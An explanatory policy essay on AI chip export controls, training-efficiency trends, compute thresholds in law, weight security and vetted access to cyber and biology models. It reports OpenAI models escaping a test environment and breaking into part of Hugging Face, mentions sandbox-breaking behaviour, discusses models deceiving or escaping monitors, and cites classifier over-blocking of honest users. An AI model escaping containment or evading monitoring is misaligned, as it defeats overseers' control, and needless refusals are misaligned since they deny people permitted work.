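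The lag may also be larger than average in particular skills. American and British evaluators found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July 2026, performed well below the newest American models at cyber tasks. If the controls are meant to delay a rival's access to dangerous capabilities, the lag in those capabilities is more relevant than the average.

### How much of the lead the controls explain

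Defenders of the controls cite China's chip shortage as evidence that the controls work. The Council on Foreign Relations calls them the only American policy that can slow China's progress in AI, because China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity.

But American companies would have more compute even without the controls, because they spend more. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies will invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. If both sides paid the same for chips, the spending gap alone would give the Americans about 7.5 times as much compute. On this rough comparison, the controls account for only about a factor of two in the 16-fold lead. Their true effect is probably larger, since Chinese companies would spend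 more if they could buy the chips they want.

Defenders of the controls would need to estimate how far behind Chinese models would be if the controls had never existed. Nobody can test this directly, and researchers can't compare places that adopted the controls at different times, as they can with American states and pharmacy laws. The H20 restriction of April 2025 is the closest substitute because it began on a known date, but it lasted only a few months and smuggling rose while it was in force. Individual cases give defenders some support. Huawei sent engineers to help the Chinese developer DeepSeek train a model on Huawei chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis also reports that using Huawei chips delayed the model.

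### Chips that report their location

Defenders of the controls also argue that the government could enforce them much better. One proposal is location verification, in which a chip regularly helps confirm where it is. Members of Congress proposed requiring this in the Chip Security Act of 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes a shift from controlling shipments to influencing what happens after a chip arrives, and location verification would continue that shift.

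The usual way to verify a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because network congestion can also cause delay. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near an approved site, but it cannot prove that a missing chip is in China.

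Even so, location checks would address the main weakness in Epoch's smuggling estimate. If every new chip had to report its location, officials would know what share had stopped confirming an approved location and could inspect those sites first. At present, an end-use check may be the last time anyone verifies where a chip is. A trial covering all the chips sold to a few high-risk countries could show within a year or two how many go missing, which would give defenders of export controls evidence that better enforcement is possible.

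Location verification would not help with chips already sold unless suppliers could add it through a software update. It also would not show who is renting a chip in a lawful data centre, which the November rule leaves to customer checks. It would probably make Chinese officials more suspicious of the American chips that Washington wants to sell, since they already worry about hidden vulnerabilities in the H200.

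### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Critics think the controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued that the American ban on the H20 "had been achieving exactly what China wanted". Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, has also argued that keeping American companies out of China benefits their Chinese rivals.

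Export controls could help Huawei improve its software, one of its main weaknesses, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Chinese AI developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's. Their use reveals faults and shows Huawei what future models will need. Epoch says developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them, so without the controls Huawei would have fewer demanding customers.

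China's own import limits weaken arguments on both sides. IFP predicted that Chinese companies would buy large numbers of H200s, more than 2 million in a year if nothing restricted them. The Chinese government then kept most of them out, so IFP overestimated how much compute the new policy would give China. But the limits also support IFP's claim that the Chinese government will protect domestic chipmakers whatever the US government does. If that claim is right, lifting the American controls would do little to slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency.

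The debate inside China suggests China's chip policy could change. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes one camp that wants to buy the best foreign chips to speed up Chinese AI and another that puts self-reliance first. If the first camp prevailed, American export controls would matter much more, because they would be the main obstacle to large imports.

Critics would have to show that the controls have added more to China's chip production than they have taken away from its imports, which is difficult for 2026. An H200 has the same processing performance as an H100, so 2 million H200s would supply 2 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Huawei's total output. Even if Huawei would have made no chips without the controls, China would have had more compute by importing the H200s, provided its own government allowed it.

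The critics' case is stronger over a longer period. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch estimates that this will reduce Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. China wanted its own memory industry before the controls, so critics would need to show that the controls sped up this growth, and by how much. Comparing Chinese investment plans from before and after December 2024 might help.

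Even with more memory, Huawei's chips would be weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per unit of memory to grow from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period, mainly because Nvidia can use manufacturing processes that Huawei can't. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

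Whether the controls can last therefore depends mostly on lithography. The wartime uranium monopoly was short-lived because other countries could find ore, but no other country has yet matched ASML's best machines. If China builds comparable ones soon after 2030, the barrier will have lasted perhaps a decade, counting from 2022. If it succeeds much sooner, critics will have been right that the barrier would be short-lived, though not necessarily that the controls caused the breakthrough.

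The United States could also restrict equipment tightly while selling more chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes limiting exports to chips about as good as China's own and capping the number sold, so that the United States keeps a fixed lead instead of the largest possible one. The cap would have to count smuggled and rented chips as well as licensed ones. Epoch's range for smuggling alone spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, so officials could not yet set the cap with much confidence.

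## How a fixed AI capability comes to need less hardware

Export controls limit how many chips a buyer can get, but developers need fewer chips to reach the same capability as researchers find training methods that use less compute. The hardware barrier therefore weakens over time, even if nobody smuggles chips.

Uranium enrichment also became more efficient, but engineers took from the 1940s to the 1960s to achieve the roughly 50-fold gain from the gas centrifuge. At the rate recent studies suggest, AI developers make a gain of that size in a little over two years.

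### The formula

Researchers measure training compute in operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by the same factor every year, then

C(t) = C0 / g^t

where C0 is the compute needed today, g is the yearly gain in efficiency and t is the number of years that have passed. The table starts with a model that needs 10^26 operations and sets g at 6. Its last column assumes a training run of 100 days on Nvidia H100 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of their maximum.

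| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |

Rules based on chip counts become less effective as a given capability comes to need fewer chips. A foreign data centre can rent up to about 758 H100s to Chinese companies without an American licence, which is far too few to train a leading model today. By this calculation, in two years that many would be nearly enough to reproduce a model that now takes 29,000.

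### Measurements of training efficiency

An early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), compared the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition program from 2012, on a standard test. By 2019 developers needed 44 times less, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. By the usual rule of thumb for computer chips, hardware also improved 11-fold over the period. Together, the two gains cut the cost of the same result nearly 500-fold.

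Language models are harder to measure because they outgrow most tests within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by combining the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute, and that factor is g.

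The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within each family share methods and data but differ in size, so compute explains most of the difference in their capability. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a g of about 6.

This figure is very uncertain, mainly because k is. The three families gave gains of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range ran from 1 (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods for their size instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9. The choice of g greatly affects how long a hardware barrier lasts.

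| Yearly gain (g) | Time for the compute needed to fall tenfold | Time for it to fall a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 15 months | 3.9 years |
| 60 | 7 months | 1.7 years |

AI companies have released some evidence of their own. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published data on the company's model training in reply to a similar release by OpenAI (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and he credited this to rapid progress in algorithms.

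That shows how much compute capable models now need, but not how quickly the amount is falling. "Most" also allows for exceptions. Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies one rate of progress to training runs of every size. Some methods may save a much larger share of the compute in a very large run than in a small one. Ho and colleagues suggest that progress might be faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21, but did not have enough data to test this. If so, the formula makes the barrier look weaker than it is, because each improvement helps less as the required run shrinks. In an invented example, the yearly gain is sixfold for runs above 10^25 operations and twofold for smaller runs. After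 three years, the model in the first table would need about 3 × 10^24 operations, between six and seven times what the formula predicts.

The formula also counts only the final training run. Developers use additional compute on experiments to find the methods, and sometimes on a larger model whose outputs train a smaller one. Ho and colleagues left out such smaller models for that reason. A group with 800 chips could therefore match the table only if others had already done the research and the group could learn of it.

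Companies keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders may progress more slowly than the leaders, but those secrets spread. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. These developers can adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, read researchers' blog posts, or pick up ideas from conversations.

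There is also no reason for g to stay constant. It may fall as researchers use up the easy improvements, and it must eventually reach some limit, though nobody knows where. It may be rising now. Radar Digital reports that METR estimates OpenAI's models have been getting better at predicting text four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as they did from 2022 to 2025, although tests of their capabilities show no equal acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of the recent speed-up in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. If AI systems are now finding some of these more efficient methods, past rates could be a poor guide to the next three years.

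### The cost of using a model

A developer pays once to train a model, and users pay for compute each time they run it. Both costs are falling, but the size of one decline does not show the size of the other.

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster than that average. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. Earlier estimates also vary widely by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found yearly falls of about 3-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 25-fold on another, and a second that found yearly falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold.

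These prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so they cannot be used as g in the formula. A developer may even spend more on training to produce a small model that is cheap to run, which lowers the cost of use but raises the training barrier.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, and this difference matters for control. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open-weight models that can run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the leading models on several tests. Training those models still took far more hardware, but once a developer has published one, limits on large clusters don't stop people from running it.

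More compute during use can also make up for less compute in training. "Reasoning" models solve harder problems by working on them for longer. Barnett thinks this could make a permitted model dangerously capable, but adds that if doing so took a great deal of compute, only large clusters could provide it, and governments might already be monitoring those.

### Laws with a compute threshold

Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Legislators like these thresholds because a developer can estimate its compute before training starts, when nobody can test the model's abilities yet. But compute is only a stand-in for capability, and how capable a model a given amount of compute can produce changes every year.

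| Rule | Threshold, in operations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 | Never enforced, and mostly repealed |

The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses a "systemic risk", which its developer must assess and reduce. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. California requires developers above its threshold to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and the largest companies have extra duties.

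As companies spend more, a fixed threshold covers more models, including many that are no longer unusual. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. At the same time, efficiency gains let capable models fall below the threshold. If g is 6, a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 operations today would fall below the EU's threshold in about 15 months. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that many leading models are already below California's threshold.

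Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts this criticism. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, from IT之家, quotes him as saying that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had already fallen outside regulation because of the 10^26 threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

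David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that the lower threshold, 10^25 operations, would burden small developers and help the richest laboratories. He also argues that it is about 100 times below the compute of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His objection about small developers is weaker if the rule covers only large ones, as Anthropic proposes. Four days after he made the compute argument, Kaplan revealed that some record-setting models had used less than 10^26 operations, so the gap is less than tenfold for at least some of the models the law is meant to cover.

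Lowering the threshold would help only temporarily. At a sixfold yearly efficiency gain, a tenfold cut restores about 15 months of coverage, after which legislators would have to cut it again. Tying the threshold to the largest training run so far would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would worsen the loss of coverage, because the threshold would rise each year while the compute needed for any given dangerous capability fell.

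Regulators could instead use a measure closer to capability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A limit on perplexity would not weaken as methods improve, because two models that predict text equally well would get the same score, however efficiently each was trained.

However, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, does not capture the effects of later training. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan wants regulators to combine tests of the finished model with measures of whether it can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to developing its successors. This would track the danger more closely than a count of operations,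 but developers could run most of these tests only after training the model.

### Why the frontier stays scarce

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of greater efficiency. The "access effect" is that more people can afford to train a model of a given capability. The "performance effect" is that everyone can train a better model with the compute they already have. Developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and keep their lead while older capabilities spread.

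An invented example shows both effects. A small developer has enough chips for 10^24 operations and never gets any more. A large developer starts with enough for 10^26 and expands its supply fourfold a year, the rate at which Anthropic's compute spending is growing, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Both use the same methods, which become six times as efficient each year. The table gives each developer's effective compute, the amount it would need to get the same result with today's methods.

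| Years from now | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^28 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^30 |

The large developer's advantage grows from 100 times to 6,400 times, but during the third year the small developer passes 10^26, where the large one began. The example exaggerates the large developer's growth, since companies use much of their compute to serve customers, and training runs may not keep growing at this pace. The small developer's progress does not depend on how fast the large one grows.

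So the most advanced AI capabilities can become limited to fewer developers while older ones become widely available. If a government mainly wants its own country to stay ahead of a rival, who can reach the most advanced capabilities matters more than how widely older ones spread. The 16-fold American advantage in training compute over China, for instance, does not shrink just because both countries learn to train more efficiently.

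### When the danger lies at a fixed level

Some dangers depend on what a model can do, however good other models are. If a model could guide a trained biologist through making a dangerous virus, the virus would be no less deadly because a company elsewhere had a better model. For such a capability, the hardware barrier lasts only until people who might misuse it have enough compute to train the model. Setting the formula equal to the compute they have, A, gives the time:

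T = ln(C0 / A) / ln(g)

If the dangerous capability needs 10^26 operations today, a group can get 10^24, and the requirement falls sixfold each year, the barrier lasts about 2.6 years. A control that halved the group's compute would add less than five months, and one that cut it by nine-tenths would add 15 months. Each further month of delay requires a larger total cut.

The largest developers can make this time useful because they will usually discover a dangerous capability first. They can warn others about it, and their stronger models may help build defences. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore wanted the leading developers to test for new risks and share what they found, and governments to prepare for the capability to spread.

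How much this helps depends on the kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a leading model can search software for flaws before weaker models can exploit them, and a company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, though many owners install it late. Biological defences take much longer. The American DNA screening policy takes 340 days to come fully into force, and in that time the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall about fivefold. Building vaccine factories and stocks of protective equipment may take years, however good the models that helped to design them.

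Giving careful people a better model therefore offsets the risk from careless people having a worse one only if defenders can act on the better model's advice before the older capability spreads. Governments would have to act when a leading developer first reports the capability, or preferably earlier, because T has already started by then.

### Whether governments could still stop

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided that AI had become too dangerous. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. His paper assumes an international agreement that bans training above a compute threshold, gathers all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, and restricts research that would undermine the ban, but lets people keep using existing models.

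He identifies 15 ways in which governments could lose this option, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. If someone finds a way to deceive the monitors, engineers can repair the monitoring. Chips that have spread to hidden sites are difficult to recover, but inspectors could find some. Progress in algorithms is "almost impossible" to reverse because nobody can make researchers forget a method. He gives the same rating to entirely new approaches to AI and to the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

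Gains in training efficiency weaken Barnett's proposed agreement because governments would have to lower the training threshold and monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips as dangerous models came to need less compute. Barnett cites estimates that efficiency improves between 3-fold and 60-fold a year, and concludes that controls on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a model that now takes 29,000 H100s 100 days to train would take a single H100 the same time after about six years.

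New methods that let scattered computers train one model together would bring that point forward. So would smuggling, since a stock of untracked chips too small to be dangerous today could be large enough later, when fewer chips are needed. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, enough for 23 clusters of 29,000. If the number of chips needed fell sixfold a year, the same stock would be enough for about 5,000 of the smaller clusters needed after three years.

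Barnett admits that nobody can say where the point of no return lies, so he wants governments to act early. He recommends tracking chips, keeping their manufacture concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor their use, requiring companies to report capabilities, and opening talks between the United States and China. He argues that these steps would cost relatively little now. His argument is more convincing for reporting and research than for limits on selling chips to small buyers, which would push many lawful users to rent chips instead.

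In *Part III*, the last of three reports on a proposed security device for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that governing the most powerful models would be enough, because they consider these the most likely source of serious international risk. The device is a processor attached to each chip that could prove to other countries how the owner had used the chip. Aarne and Petrie expect that some people would still get small amounts of unregistered compute, but that this would probably not stop governments from controlling the most powerful models.

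Aarne and Petrie's argument is strong for dangers that appear only at the frontier, such as a model that could automate most AI research or give one state a decisive military advantage. The large clusters needed to build such a model are expensive, use a lot of power and are hard to hide. For a danger that appears at a fixed level of capability, the argument holds only while "small amounts" of compute are too small to reach that level. They also acknowledge that extracting a powerful model from their system might require tampering with only one device.

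On LessWrong, the user backslashN feared that Kaplan's figures were bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal would let researchers publish better training methods freely, because it assumes that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the proposal's designers had thought, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that this year's methods would cut that to 10^26, which is still a very large training run.

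If those guesses are right, monitoring large clusters would work today and perhaps for a few more years. A government could try to extend that period by slowing the improvement in methods as well as limiting hardware. In the earlier example, cutting the yearly gain from sixfold to threefold would make the barrier last 4.2 years instead of 2.6, which adds more time than denying the group nine-tenths of its chips. California's governor has recommended one such measure. According to Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, it would give the state legal authority to cap the compute that a company lets AI systems use for AI research.

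The legislature has not yet acted on that recommendation, and a cap in one state would not bind developers in China. Limits on human researchers would be even harder to enforce. Barnett suggests regularly interviewing the fairly small number of people who can advance the field, but inspectors would have to trust their answers, and a researcher could move to a country that refused to take part.

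## Restricting who may use or copy a model

Limits on chips do little to stop someone who obtains a model that another developer has already trained. The model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it.

Unlike uranium or a chemical, model weights are easy to copy. A copy costs almost nothing, and the original owner still has the file. Running a model does not use it up the way an experiment uses up a chemical. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies. Without secrecy, company policy or law, a trained model would be scarce only for people who lacked the hardware to run it.

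The hardware needed to run a model can still be a real obstacle. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and running it can take 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, describes the model as open but not runnable by most people who hold it. But people can rent hardware, and smaller models need much less of it. People can also keep a file that is impractical to run today until chips are cheaper.

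### Keeping the weights secret

All other restrictions depend on keeping the model's weights secure, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's filters. The developer has to control which employees and machines can reach the files, and mostly checks these controls itself. A thief who copies the weights once has the whole model permanently, whereas a thief who steals plutonium has only the amount taken. The owner may not notice the theft, because the original files are still there.

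In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate how ready various safeguards are for use. They see no technical obstacle to limiting open releases or controlling who uses a model, but think weight security still needs significant work. They give their lowest rating to two ideas for making the theft of a model less harmful: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes.

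Keeping a model's weights secret does not restrain its developer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, without any outsider having to steal the weights. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off for the test. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards should cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

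### Refusals and account checks

Most people use the leading models online. The weights stay on the provider's computers, so the provider can check each request before answering it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that let the company offer it to everyone.

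Those safeguards include classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests. They block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing exploits (working attacks on software flaws). An older Claude model answers the blocked requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

If a classifier fails once, the user gets an answer that the provider should have withheld. The provider can still improve the classifier and close the user's account.

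Classifiers also block honest users. Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary. OpenAI has warned that the safeguards on its Astra model may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

Account checks are also meant to prevent distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation has helped Chinese developers stay close to American ones. Providers have limited legal recourse. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights, so developers complain that distillation breaks their terms of service, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

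### Stronger versions for vetted users

A classifier that stops attackers can also stop defenders, because both look for flaws in software, so the leading laboratories relax the safeguards for users they have vetted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Responding to attacks and confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests and exploit writing | Authorized tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
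| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID, while organizations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Red-team applicants also need evidence of their work, such as professional certifications or a past test report. The US government helps review applications for the top tier. Applicants must attest that they have certain security controls, such as multi-factor authentication.

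Approved users still may not do certain things, including extortion and mass destruction of data. Anthropic keeps records of what they do to look for misuse, although an organization with an existing exemption can avoid this for its internal work. Anthropic can withdraw access at any time. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

The contract for OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme forbids customers from sharing or reselling their access and requires them to report suspected misuse immediately. OpenAI can suspend them without a refund. If someone breaks the terms using a customer's account and a third party is harmed, the customer must cover the resulting claims, which gives it a financial reason to watch its staff. OpenAI does not expect these checks to prevent all misuse.

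OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, to a small group of vetted customers on November 5, 2026. The company rates the model's cyber capabilities "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, requests through the programming interface must by default come from approved networks, which makes a stolen account less useful.

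Biology programmes work in a similar way. In April 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, to qualified customers. It also offers vetted organizations access to its main models for biology, under the terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The terms cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders and a named person who monitors access. A customer that suspects misuse must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. These conditions are partly aimed at misuse by trusted scientists, which controls on materials do little to prevent.

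The companies have published strong results for defenders. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also developed exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In an Anthropic test with 1,829 known flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. A less restricted version of an ordinary model can therefore be nearly as capable as the special one, so much of the barrier consists of safeguards and vetting.

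These results measure how much honest users gain, but not how often a dishonest applicant would be approved. Wrongly approving one applicant matters more than missing one harmful request, because an impostor would have the less restricted service until the provider noticed. To measure how often this happens, an outside body could submit false applications to each programme, as GAO did in its covert tests of radioactive-source licensing, and publish the share that succeed.

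### Holding a model back

A developer can also delay or withhold a release. It tests the model against its own danger thresholds and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected technology and security firms and ruled out a public release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI*. Anthropic said models of that class would have to wait for adequate safeguards.

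If the developer misjudges the danger, the public gets a model it should not have. The developer can still withdraw the model as long as it is available only online.

The US government forced such a withdrawal in June 2026. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a directive from President Trump barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. Two weeks later, the government let Mythos 5 return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved customers.

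The episode shows how quickly a provider can withdraw a model, but the withdrawal may have been a mistake. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risks beyond those other public models already posed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). He said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action.

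Such restrictions have often been short-lived. By August, Anthropic had put Mythos 5 into a security product for more defenders (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In November, it offered Fable 5.2 to all its users.

### Comparison with licensed materials

A company that sells a controlled chemical can no longer track it after delivery, when diversion often happens, whereas a provider that serves a model online never hands the model over.

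| | Licensed chemical | Model served online | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The buyer | The provider | Anyone who downloads it |
| Can the supplier watch its use? | Rarely | Usually | No |
| Can the supplier take it back? | With difficulty | Yes, at once | No |
| Does use consume it? | Usually | No | No |

A weak check can still be effective if it is repeated many times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has a 3 percent chance of noticing each harmful request and a project takes 100 requests. The chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent. On average, however, the provider would notice only after about 33 requests, and by then the user might have learned what they needed. The real chance of detection would also be lower, because the calculation treats the requests as independent, and a user whose disguise works once will probably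 get away with it again.

This kind of control reduces customers' privacy. Records of security work describe the weak points of a customer's systems, so the customer has to trust the provider to protect those records. Exemptions from record-keeping address that concern but also reduce the provider's ability to spot misuse.

### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. If an open-weight model can do what a restricted model does, the restriction no longer keeps that ability from people with enough hardware. A restriction can therefore work only as long as open-weight models lag behind the restricted one.

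Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as a given open one, then comparing release dates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes the source of the newest figures, a tracker that the engineer Sebastian Raschka updated in December 2026.

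| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Mostly 2 to 6 months |

The best open model in Raschka's tracker, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Fable 5.1 only 64 days after Fable's release. But Raschka uses a general index and compares open models only with closed ones that the public can use. A model that a company restricts to vetted users may have had the same abilities for longer. The cyber figures, which suggest a lag of about half a year, are more relevant to a restriction on hacking.

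In AISI's tests on 70 short cyber tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises, and the network had no active defenders.

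It is unclear whether the cyber lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so it has shrunk by AISI's own figures, but Epoch's later estimate is near the top of AISI's new range. AISI also cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will soon match the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview made in April 2026. AISI tested only cyber skills, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

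Test scores may make open models look closer to closed models than they are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores. Users with limited hardware face a larger gap. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. This hardware obstacle will weaken as the compute needed for a given ability falls.

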